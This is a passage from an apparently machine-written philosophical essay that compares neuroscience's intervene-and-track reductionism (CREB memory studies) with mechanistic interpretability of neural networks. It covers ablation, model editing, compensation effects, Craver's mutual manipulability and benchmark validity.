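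In 2000, Jeffrey Kogan, Paul Frankland and Alcino Silva found the same pattern in social memory. A mouse normally spends less time sniffing a young mouse that it has met before. Mice without the two forms of CREB recognized the young mouse after 30 minutes but not after 24 hours. The result at 30 minutes shows that the mice could smell the other animal, took an interest in it and could remember it for a while, so what they lacked was lasting memory.

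In *The first two decades of CREB-memory research*, Bickle (2021) argues that such experiments link molecules directly to memory. Mechanists such as Carl Craver would put several levels in between: molecules change the connections between neurons, the neurons form a map of the animal's surroundings, and the map guides the animal. Bickle accepts that the neurons and maps exist and that changing CREB affects them, but thinks an explanation of the behavior in these experiments can leave them out.

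Bickle's evidence is what the scientists did and wrote. For example, Bourtchouladze and colleagues called CREB a component of memory consolidation, the process that makes memories last, rather than a component of an intermediate process. Bickle admits that conclusions drawn from published papers are fallible. A more basic problem is that the scientists were not trying to settle what reduction requires. Their papers can show that they link molecules to memory without mentioning other levels, but whether such a link is a reduction depends on those requirements.

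### Observing, disabling and enhancing

A single experiment of this kind is weak evidence, because removing a protein might harm memory indirectly, for instance by making neurons unhealthy. In a 2014 book, Silva, Anthony Landreth and Bickle asked for several kinds of evidence. *New research tools suggest a “levels-less” image of the behaving organism* (Bickle, De Sousa and Silva, 2022) summarizes them as observing a molecular mechanism, disabling it and enhancing it. Bickle and Aaron Kostko later added that researchers should plan these experiments so that the results fit together into one causal pathway.

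In research on fear memory, for example, Sheena Josselyn and colleagues used a virus to add extra copies of the CREB gene to about 15% of the neurons in the lateral amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The mice then remembered better that a tone came before a shock. One such memory activates about 25% of the region's neurons, so if extra CREB made no difference to which neurons took part, about 4% of the region's neurons (0.15 × 0.25) should both have extra CREB and be active in the memory. But neurons with extra CREB were three to four times as likely as untreated neurons to be active when mice recalled the tone. Neurons with a defective version of CREB were one-twelfth as likely.

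In a follow-up experiment, Jin-Hee Han and colleagues killed the neurons with extra CREB after the mice had learned to fear the tone. The mice permanently lost the memory. Killing a similar number of randomly chosen neurons had no effect.

Each step has a counterpart in research on neural networks:

| Step | Mice | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Mark the neurons that are active during recall | Probe the activations for information about the task |
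| Disable | Remove the gene for CREB | Ablate a component |
| Enhance | Add copies of the gene | Steer the network by strengthening or adding activations |
| Integrate | Fit the results into one pathway | Connect the components into a circuit |
| Track | Measure sniffing, or freezing in fear | Run a benchmark |

Studies of neural networks often only disable components. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes an experiment that also activated features, to study how Claude avoids making up answers. The researchers observed that some features make Claude decline to answer by default, and that other features, which respond to familiar names, suppress the features for declining. Claude declines when asked about "Michael Batkin", a name it doesn't know. When the researchers activated the features for known answers, Claude said that Batkin plays chess. It said the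 same when they inhibited the features for unknown names or for declining.

The three kinds of evidence agree here, as Silva, Landreth and Bickle require. The tracking of behavior is less impressive, because an example built around one unknown name is a much weaker test than a benchmark.

### Language units in language models

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, followed the methods of neuroscience more closely. Neuroscientists locate the brain's language regions by scanning people while they read sentences and lists of made-up words. The language regions respond more strongly to the sentences. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 240 of each to 18 language models and looked for the units whose responses to the two differed most. A unit is one of the numbers in a layer's output, so a version of Llama with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer has 131,072 units.

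They then ablated the top 1% of these language-selective units in ten models and ran three language benchmarks. One of them, BLiMP, tests whether a model prefers the correct sentence in a pair, so guessing gives 50%. These are the averages across the ten models:

| Condition | All three benchmarks | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| Without a random 1% of units | 70.9 | 80.8 |
| Without the top 1% of language units | 44.8 | 58.7 |

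This work meets Bickle's original standard for reduction. The researchers intervened on small parts of the network, measured the effect with accepted tests, and showed that ablating other units did little harm.

It is less clear that AlKhamissi and colleagues found units for language in particular. In people, damage to the language regions can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact, but they acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the input and so fails at any task presented in words. When they asked a damaged version of Mistral-7B to continue "The quick brown fox", it mostly repeated the word "fool". The CREB mice could still recognize another mouse after 30 minutes, which ruled out many other explanations for their failure at 24 hours, but the ablated models have no comparable ability left that could be tested to rule out such explanations.

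The same method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing activations on hard and easy arithmetic, and for theory-of-mind units by comparing activations on stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. They found evidence of specialized reasoning units in three of ten models and specialized theory-of-mind units in four.

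Some of this evidence is weak. If the units serve demanding tasks, ablating them should lower scores more on harder questions. But in Phi-3.5, one of the three models with supposed reasoning units, ablation lowered the score on a mathematics benchmark by 14.0 percentage points on the easiest questions and only 4.6 on the hardest. LLaMA-2-13B, another of the three, scored 29.4% before ablation on questions where guessing gives 25%, so it showed little ability that ablation could remove.

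Ablating the reasoning units of Qwen2.5-3B lowered its mathematics score from 48.8% to 39.8%, but ablating random units as a control lowered it to 39.4%, so the drop alone does not show that the reasoning units have a special role in mathematics. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) uses a further control, ablating the units that are least active during the task.

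The method may work better with narrower labels, because more abilities should then survive the ablation. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) located the units most responsive to each of 67 features of English syntax in seven models, and found that these units causally support the models' performance on syntax. Researchers can then check whether ablating the units for one feature spares the others.

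### Transistors that seem to belong to one game

An ablation can pass these checks and still mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s computer chip, running the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. They disabled its transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

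Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. Transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two digits, and one game may depend on an operation that the others don't need. Although a neuroscientist who knew nothing about computers might conclude that the chip has *Donkey Kong* transistors, none of its transistors is specific to that game. Jonas and Kording therefore doubted that the results would carry over to other games.

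Bickle discusses a similar worry about ruthless reductionism that William Bechtel, another mechanist, had raised. Geneticists often claimed to have explained a trait as soon as they found a gene responsible for it, although many other genes and the environment also contributed. In Bechtel's view, someone who looks only at molecules is likely to overestimate the role of the few that the experiment singled out.

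The later requirement of integration would help with the chip, because anyone who traced the signals into and out of a supposed *Donkey Kong* transistor would find that it helps perform addition. Testing more games would also help. Similarly, researchers who tested Llama-3.1-8B only on sums would miss that it uses the same mechanism for questions about months.

### Changing a fact where it isn't stored

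Enhancing a component, or giving it new content, can also mislead. Several methods for changing what a model "knows" first find where it stores a fact, then edit the weights there. A successful edit seems to confirm the location. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J had completed correctly.

They located facts by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the representation of "The Space Needle" lowers the probability to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original state at one token and a few neighboring layers, and measures how far the probability recovers:

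tracing effect = p(Seattle, noisy prompt with restored state) − p(Seattle, noisy prompt).

A large effect means that the restored state carries much of the information that the model needs for its answer.

Hase and colleagues edited facts with ROME, a method that changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer they tested except the last.

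If edits work best where a fact is stored, a large tracing effect at a layer should predict a successful edit there. At layer 6, the correlation between the two was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Since edits succeeded almost everywhere, there wasn't much variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report the same result for other editing methods, measures of success, models and datasets.

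They also tried variants of the editing task, such as erasing or amplifying a fact. Tracing was related to success in one variant, where the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite the noise. They designed this variant to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Even then, the choice of layer predicted success much better than tracing did.

A researcher can produce a behavior by changing a component that the network does not normally rely on for it. This is possible because all layers write to the same residual stream, so a strong enough change at many different points can push the output towards a new answer. A successful edit is therefore not enough for a reduction, which has to identify what produces the behavior in the unedited network.

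The fear-memory experiments also added something to neurons. Extra CREB changed which neurons stored the memory, so to some extent it forced them into a job they would not otherwise have done. But Josselyn and colleagues were studying how the brain assigns memories to neurons, and they also found that neurons with defective CREB were less likely to store the memory. Together, these results support the conclusion that CREB normally influences which neurons are chosen. A successful edit to GPT-J lacks similar supporting evidence, because for many of the facts the tracing results point to layers other than the one edited.

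### Networks that compensate for damage

Researchers may also disable an important component and see little change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts. They compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the logit of the model's top-scoring answer. The total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers disable the layer and let all later layers respond.

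For most prompts and layers, the total effect of disabling a layer was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose the disabled layer's output. Later attention layers contributed more than before, and some late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred answer's logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, where this compensation was strongest, the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

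Suppose that a layer adds 10 to the logit of the right answer, but later layers restore 7 of that when the layer is disabled. Disabling the layer then lowers the logit by only 3. If the right answer was ahead by 5, the model still gets the question right, and its benchmark score doesn't change. A researcher who only disabled the layer and measured the score would conclude that the layer had nothing to do with the answer.

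GPT-2 small's backup name movers are an earlier example of the same effect. One suggested cause was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might make the network robust to damage. McGrath and colleagues ruled this out for their model, which was trained without dropout.

Mice also compensate. The team that produced the CREB mice reported in 1994 that the mice made more of a related protein, CREM. If CREM took over some of CREB's functions, CREB is more important than the mice's memory problems indicate. CREM might even explain why their short-term memory was normal, but drug experiments make that less likely. Drugs that briefly block the production of all new proteins also prevent lasting memories while sparing short-term ones, and a brief treatment gives the animal less time to compensate.

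Acting quickly does not solve the problem in a network, because later layers respond during the same run, without any change to the weights. But researchers can isolate a layer's direct effect by disabling it while holding every later layer at its original values, and nobody can do the equivalent in a mouse.

This remedy is awkward for ruthless reductionism because it requires looking at what happens between the intervention and the behavior. McGrath and colleagues conclude that researchers must investigate changes later in the network as well as measure the total effect of an ablation. Bickle could answer that such measurements only help researchers interpret an experiment and are not part of the final explanation. That answer works when the intermediate steps pass an effect along unchanged, but when they cancel most of it, an explanation that omits them gets the size of the effect wrong.

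McGrath and colleagues also ask whether the component responsible for the answer in such a case is the layer that produces it in the intact network or the layers that would produce it if that layer were disabled. Intervene and track does not settle this. A reduction of what the network actually does would include only the layer that produces the answer, while a reduction of its ability to answer correctly even when damaged would also have to include the backup layers.

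### Which level is lowest?

Bickle describes neuroscience as intervening at lower and lower levels as its tools improve. Early experimenters removed whole regions of the brain, and later ones can alter a single gene in selected cells. The lowest level that researchers can manipulate within a neural network is the single weight, and they could change any weight from the start. If ruthless reductionism requires intervening at the lowest available level, Bickle would skip circuits of attention heads, which are at an intermediate level.

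Reducing capabilities directly to weights, without identifying circuits, would make reduction far too easy. Anyone can trace an output back to the weights by running the network, so every capability would count as explained as soon as training ended. Intervening on particular weights is more informative, but a typical result would be that changing a certain thousand weights lowers accuracy on sums. Such a result meets the requirement to intervene and track, but without some account of what the weights do, it doesn't help predict which sums the network will get wrong.

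The lowest level at which an intervention changes behavior is not always the best level for explaining that behavior. The transistors in the chip that runs a network are at a lower level than the network's circuits, and damaging the right ones would change the network's answers. But the same network can run on a different chip and give practically the same answers, and hardly anyone would look to the transistors to explain how the network adds.

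McGrath and colleagues write that, unlike most scientists, interpretability researchers know the complete causal structure of the networks they study, down to the individual parameter. But the parameters have no obvious meaning, and it is unclear how to group them. Researchers start with the weights and work up, looking for groups they can understand, whereas neuroscientists started with behavior and brain regions and worked down to molecules.

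A more charitable reading of Bickle allows for circuits. CREB explains memory only as part of a chain in which a signal reaches a receptor on the neuron, the concentration of a messenger molecule rises, enzymes become active, CREB switches on genes, and connections between neurons grow stronger. A circuit is a similar chain of components, so it may be a better counterpart to the molecular pathway than any single weight is. Bickle also suggests replacing talk of levels with talk of coarser and finer descriptions of the same organism. A circuit would then be a coarser description of certain weights, and using it would not add a level between the weights and the behavior.

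Bickle and colleagues have since moved further from the original position. They write that even a sophisticated reductionist approach can miss important parts of a complex system, because it manipulates components one at a time. They welcome new tools that let experimenters alter one molecule while watching both cells and circuits respond. Researchers can already do the equivalent in a neural network, where they can record every activation during any intervention. If this is the method Bickle now recommends, it no longer favors skipping circuits.

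### Is psychology only a heuristic?

Some philosophers object that neuroscience will always need psychology, however much it learns about molecules. Without psychologists' distinction between short-term and lasting memory, nobody would have tested the CREB mice at both 30 minutes and 24 hours. Bickle replies that higher-level sciences such as psychology have a heuristic role in helping scientists find the molecular mechanisms. Once experiments have established a mechanism, the explanation runs from the molecules through the nerves to the muscles and no longer needs the psychological concepts.

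This reply is plausible for a single piece of behavior. A mouse's cells may completely explain why it sniffed a particular young mouse for so long. The reply is less convincing for the general finding, because mice without the two forms of CREB also fail long-term tests of object recognition and of avoiding a food that made them ill. The tests involve different movements and senses, but they all require the animal to remember something for a long time.

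Bickle could say that these failures have CREB in common. But CREB is active in other organs too. Günther Schütz, the molecular biologist whose laboratory supplied the mice, was studying its role in the liver. To explain why a lack of CREB causes these particular failures, one has to specify which of CREB's effects matter, and the obvious way to do that is to mention memory.

The language units raise the same issue. In the 32-layer example, the top 1% of units is a list of 1,310 positions in a network. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected them because they respond more to sentences than to lists of made-up words. Nothing else about the list explains why these units belong together, so for now the capability label is part of the explanation. That may change if someone finds out what each unit computes, and "language" would then have served as a heuristic in Bickle's sense.

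### If the benchmark is invalid

Even if the final explanation could do without capability labels, the tracking step would still depend on them, because someone has to decide which test measures the capability. If the test measures something else, the intervention still shows that a component affects the scores, but the researcher will mislabel the component.

The theory-of-mind experiment by AlKhamissi and colleagues shows how this could happen. In the benchmark, called ToMi, someone moves an object while another character is either present or absent, and the model chooses between two answers about where that character thinks the object is. If the character was absent, the right answer is the old location (a false belief). If the character was present, it is the new one (a true belief). The table gives the percentage of right answers from two models:

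| Model and condition | False belief | True belief |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, intact | 97.8 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without theory-of-mind units | 93.5 | 44.7 |
| Phi-3.5, intact | 50.7 | 86.4 |
| Phi-3.5, without theory-of-mind units | 17.8 | 98.5 |
| Phi-3.5, without random units | 17.8 | 96.9 |

Qwen answers false-belief questions almost perfectly but does worse than guessing on true-belief questions, where the character saw the object move. This suggests that it tends to name the old location whatever the character saw. An evaluator who asked only about false beliefs would miss this and rate its theory of mind as nearly perfect. Ablating Qwen's theory-of-mind units lowered its false-belief score a little and raised its true-belief score, as one would expect if the ablation had slightly weakened the tendency to name the old location.

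The ablation seems to have made Phi name the new location almost every time. Phi scored far below 50% on false-belief questions and nearly 100% on the other kind, whereas a model that had simply lost theory of mind and was guessing would score about 50% on both. Ablating random units had the same effect. If the researchers had tracked only false beliefs and left out the random control, they could have mistaken the low score for a loss of theory of mind and reported that they had found its basis in Phi.

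Tests of animal memory can go wrong in similar ways, so experimenters include controls. Bickle and colleagues describe a study of how mice link two memories. The mice explored one cage and, five hours later, another. Two days after that, they received a shock in the second cage. When the experimenters later put them in the first cage, where they had never been shocked, they froze there too, as though remembering one cage brought back the other. Mice that had become fearful in general would also have frozen, so the experimenters tested them in a third, unfamiliar cage, where they froze little. Mice that had explored the first two cages a week apart froze only in the one where they had been shocked.

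Evaluators can build the same kind of control into benchmarks, as ToMi does by including cases where a character's belief is true. They have to do this before anyone intervenes on a circuit, because a lower score after an ablation doesn't show whether the benchmark measured theory of mind or a preference for one location.

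## Is the relation mechanistic explanation instead of reduction?

Bickle's account links a molecule to a behavior and leaves out what happens between them. Carl Craver, William Bechtel and the other "new mechanists" hold that what happens in between is the explanation, because scientists explain a phenomenon by showing how the parts of a mechanism work together to produce it. If they are right, a circuit could explain a capability without any bridge laws, and perhaps without reducing the capability.

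### Explaining without laws

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) says most mechanists now define a mechanism as a set of parts whose organized actions and interactions give rise to a phenomenon. Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that backs up when someone touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons carry the signal to the motor neurons, and these make the muscles contract. The explanation contains no law about worms and requires no deduction.

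Mechanists think Nagel's standard for explanation is too strict, because biology has few laws and its explanations rarely take the form of arguments. They also think it is too lenient, because a mere redescription can pass as an explanation. The leniency is the bigger problem for neural networks. Nagel's followers need an extra condition to stop a complete table of a network's outputs from counting as an explanation. Mechanists can reject the table without that condition because it is a "phenomenal model", which describes inputs and outputs but none of the causes inside the network.

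Mechanists accept incomplete explanations. They call a description with known gaps a mechanism sketch, and the account of how GPT-2 small picks the right name is one, since it leaves the MLPs unexplained. A "how-possibly" description explains how parts could produce the phenomenon, but it is false if the real parts work differently. Claude's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 is a false how-possibly description.

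Organization distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate. The mass of a pile of sand is the sum of the masses of its grains, and rearranging them doesn't change the total. One stage of factual recall is close to an aggregate, because the subject heads and relation heads add their effects to the logits. The heads that pick the right name are more tightly organized, since some redirect the attention of others, so mechanists have more to explain there.

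On this view, levels exist only within a particular mechanism. An attention head is at a lower level than the completion of a sentence because it is a working part of that process, not because it is smaller. Craver, Tabery and Illari (2024) warn in *Notes to Mechanisms in Science* that their remarks about reduction apply only to levels in this sense, not to levels of size or complexity.

### Craver's test for parts

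Most components of a network have little to do with any given answer, so mechanists need a way to tell which ones belong to the mechanism. In 2007 Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. The activity of a component X is relevant to the behavior of a system S if:

1. X is part of S;
2. some change to X's activity changes the behavior of S;
3. some change to the behavior of S changes X's activity.

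Three kinds of experiment bear on the last two conditions. The table shows how they apply to one of the worm's sensory neurons and one of GPT-2 small's name movers.

| Experiment | Worm | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the part | Remove the neuron, tap the head and see whether the worm still backs up | Ablate the head, give the prompt and see whether the right name still wins |
| Stimulate the part | Send current into the neuron and see whether the worm backs up | Make the head attend to one name and see whether the model favors that name |
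| Start the whole process | Tap the head and record from the neuron | Give the prompt and record what the head attends to |

Passing the test is enough to show that a component is relevant. To show that it is irrelevant, researchers must find that neither kind of change has any effect. If only one does, the test is inconclusive. This happens when a network stores information it never uses, since the information varies with the task but removing it changes nothing. It also happens when later layers make up for the loss of an earlier one.

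Michael Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter objected in 2016 that the third condition makes no sense. To test whether one thing affects another, an experimenter has to change the first without directly changing the second. But the worm's backing up consists of neurons firing and muscles contracting, so nobody can change it without changing some of those events. A whole also cannot cause its own parts to act. In an example from David Lewis, speaking a whole sentence does not cause the speaker to speak its first half.

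Craver, Glennan and Povich reply that experimenters never intervene on the whole in this sense. They start the process and watch both a part and the result:

input → … → X's activity → … → output.

Tapping the head makes the neuron fire, and the firing makes the worm back up. A component is relevant if it lies on the causal path between the input and the output. Each experiment in the table tests part of this claim, and none requires a whole to cause its parts.

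Craver and colleagues add a matching condition. The activity that researchers produce or block in a component must be of the same kind and in the same range as its activity when the process runs normally. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes the neuron fire faster. Extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but brushing the head never does. Without the matching condition, these two experiments would seem to show that the neuron's firing is part of a mechanism by which brushing kills cells.

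This condition is useful for networks. Activation patching largely meets it, because it inserts an activation that the network produced on another input. Steering a network with a very large activation may violate it, and so may the edits to GPT-J that worked at almost every layer. Craver and colleagues admit that they cannot yet define "same kind" or "overlapping range" in general.

Philosophers still disagree about whether the new version succeeds. Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, deny that it removes the confusion while keeping the spirit of the original, and Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, is still examining proposals for an empirical test. The objection about wholes and parts should trouble interpretability researchers less than neuroscientists, because the prompt, the activations and the logits are plainly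 separate quantities. But the revised test only finds the components that help turn certain prompts into certain answers, so someone still has to decide which prompts and answers count as addition.

### Neural networks as mechanisms

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that researchers should study complex AI systems much as biologists study organisms. Their main example is a curve-detecting circuit in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Chris Olah and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond to curves and traced their connections back to the input. The circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five layers, but a short description covers it: simple filters build up lines and early curves, which combine into curves.

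To test whether the neurons were instead detecting a few particular curved objects, Olah and colleagues used artificial images. The neurons responded to curves whatever their color and whether or not they were filled in. The team then set the weights of a network by hand to follow the proposed design, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. Mechanists call this last step recomposition. It shows that the proposed parts are enough to detect curves, which ablation alone cannot show.

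In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, Rabiza (2024) uses the same case but asks whether a network is really a mechanism. Computers usually simulate networks by multiplying matrices, so an artificial neuron is not a physical part with a shape and a location. Rabiza answers that a functional description still constrains what hardware could run the network, so it counts as a mechanism sketch with the physical details left out. Such a sketch seems enough to explain capabilities, since they hardly depend on the hardware.

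Neither account requires researchers to explain a network down to its lowest level. Kästner and Crook think that fairly abstract descriptions are often enough, without details about parameters. Rabiza thinks practical interests determine where an explanation stops, so a developer looking for a bug needs more detail than a user deciding whether to trust the system.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, go further and question whether a network has a single correct division into parts. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. In one experiment that Rabiza describes, a layer of 512 neurons yielded over 4,000 features. Other settings produce more or fewer features, and one feature may split into several. Williams and colleagues think this is a problem only for someone who assumes that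 a single list of features must be the true one. They would judge each list by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose.

By contrast, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that each network has one ideal explanation for its behavior on a given range of inputs. They define the explanations that interpretability researchers seek by four properties:

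- **Model-level:** they explain the network itself, not the software around it.
- **Ontic:** they refer to things that are really there, not to useful fictions.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** they follow the causes step by step from input to output.
- **Falsifiable:** evidence could show them to be wrong.

An explanation is "explanatorily faithful" if its intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer. This standard is stricter than the faithfulness scores used for circuits, which compare only outputs.

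The two positions are closer than they look, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for a particular reader depends on that reader's concepts and goals. Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of interpretations of a small XOR network that all fit its activations, so matching the activations is not enough to choose one. Neither position fully deals with this result. Pluralism helps when two descriptions differ in level of detail, such as one of single neurons and one of groups, but not when they attribute different logical operations to the same neuron.

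Williams and colleagues reject the contrast between studying a network's internal workings and studying its behavior. Behavioral studies reveal what needs explaining, and the pattern of a model's mistakes can count against a proposed mechanism, as it did against the idea that GPT-J fails to carry in arithmetic.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that capability evaluations usually test a system, which may combine a model with special prompts, a sampling method and tools such as a calculator, while a circuit explains only the model's probabilities for the next token. If the calculator does the arithmetic, no circuit in the model explains why the system gets its sums right. A mechanist can answer that the calculator is part of the mechanism, but in that case the capability belongs to the whole system and evaluators should not credit it to the model.

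### When the explanation changes the phenomenon

Finding a mechanism often changes what scientists think they were explaining, which Bechtel and Robert Richardson call "reconstituting the phenomenon". The image model CLIP, which Kästner and Crook discuss, shows how this could happen to the description of a capability. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. They also found neurons in the model that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. An evaluator who had written "recognizes objects" might now write "recognizes what an image refers to, in pictures or in words", a description that fits the answer "phone".

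A single label can also turn out to cover several abilities, as "introspection" did in research on language models. Early studies, as Williams and colleagues recount, measured only whether a model's reports about itself were accurate. But a model can describe itself accurately by drawing on general knowledge about language models. Later experiments therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behavior better than a second model trained on its outputs. Anthropic researchers then inserted states into a model and tested whether it noticed. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald distinguished noticing that something had changed from knowing what the inserted state was about, and argued that the experiments showed only the first. The label now covers at least three abilities. Much of this division came from philosophical distinctions, and the interventions showed which of the abilities had evidence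 behind it.

Labels can also merge, for example if evaluators learn that a model uses the same mechanism to do sums and to answer questions about months, as Llama-3.1-8B does.

It is less clear how to decide whether a redescribed capability is still the same one. Francken, Slors and Craver (2022), in *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, describe a circularity that may keep mechanists from settling this by examining the circuits. Scientists find out whether two tasks draw on the same capacity by checking whether they engage the same mechanism. But to decide whether two mechanisms are the same, they have to know which differences matter and where each mechanism ends, and that depends on which capacity the mechanism is supposed to explain.

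The questions about months illustrate this circularity. To find the month six months after August, a model has to treat August as 8, add 6 and turn 14 into February. If the conversions are part of the mechanism, sums and month questions have different mechanisms that share a component, but if the conversions are only background, both have the same mechanism. An evaluator interested in arithmetic would probably call them background, while one interested in calendars would not. Experiments can show what each step does, but not whether the conversions are part of the mechanism.

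Francken and colleagues hold that a classification has to respect the causal facts, though more than one can do so. Once an evaluator has fixed the phenomenon, which components contribute to it is an objective question. But the account doesn't limit how far researchers may redefine a phenomenon. Schaffner's demand for a strong analogy was vague, but it at least required a comparison between the old claim and the new one. Without such a requirement, researchers could go from "can reason" to "completes familiar patterns of argument" in a series of reasonable steps and keep the same label throughout.

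### Is this a rival to reduction?

Craver denies that mechanistic explanation is reduction. He argues that scientists explain a thing by its surroundings and its role in a larger system as well as by its parts. For example, they explain a neuron's firing partly by what it contributes to a worm's movement. Mechanists also generally hold that higher-level things are real causes. Williams and colleagues apply the same reasoning to neural networks and conclude that interpretability researchers can dismiss the charge of reductionism, because they need not treat lower-level mechanisms as more important or more real.

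Others see less conflict. Bechtel regards explanation by parts as reductive, but adds that a mechanism's behavior depends on how the parts are organized and on their surroundings, which scientists have to study at a higher level. Schaffner (2006) and Raphael van Riel (2014) also hold that mechanistic explanation is compatible with reduction or similar to it. Schaffner's partial reductions, with their gaps and exceptions, look much like mechanism sketches.

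The disagreement is partly about what "reduction" means. If it means deriving one theory from another, mechanistic explanation is a rival, since it requires neither theories nor derivations. If it means that the higher-level thing is nothing over and above the lower-level things, Craver's own account comes close to reduction, since he and his coauthors write that the higher-level activity "just is" the organized activities of the parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that identifying higher-level capacities with what realizes them is arguably a form of reductive functionalism.

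Even so, Craver and colleagues assert an identity between activities, and a capability is not an activity. On their account, a mechanism exists only while it is doing something, and they compare a mechanism without activity to a stopped clock. But a network can still have the ability to add when nobody is running it. So one can accept that adding 36 and 59 on a particular occasion was nothing more than the activity of certain heads and MLPs, and still ask whether the ability to add is identical to having a circuit of that kind.

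The answer affects what an evaluator may report. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a dangerous task, and researchers then find the circuit for the task intact. If having the capability is the same as having the circuit, the model can still do the task, and the evaluator may report this without finding a prompt that makes the model do it. If the circuit only explains the capability, finding it intact is a strong reason to suspect that the model can still do the task, but the evaluator still has to show that the model would succeed under some conditions a user could create.
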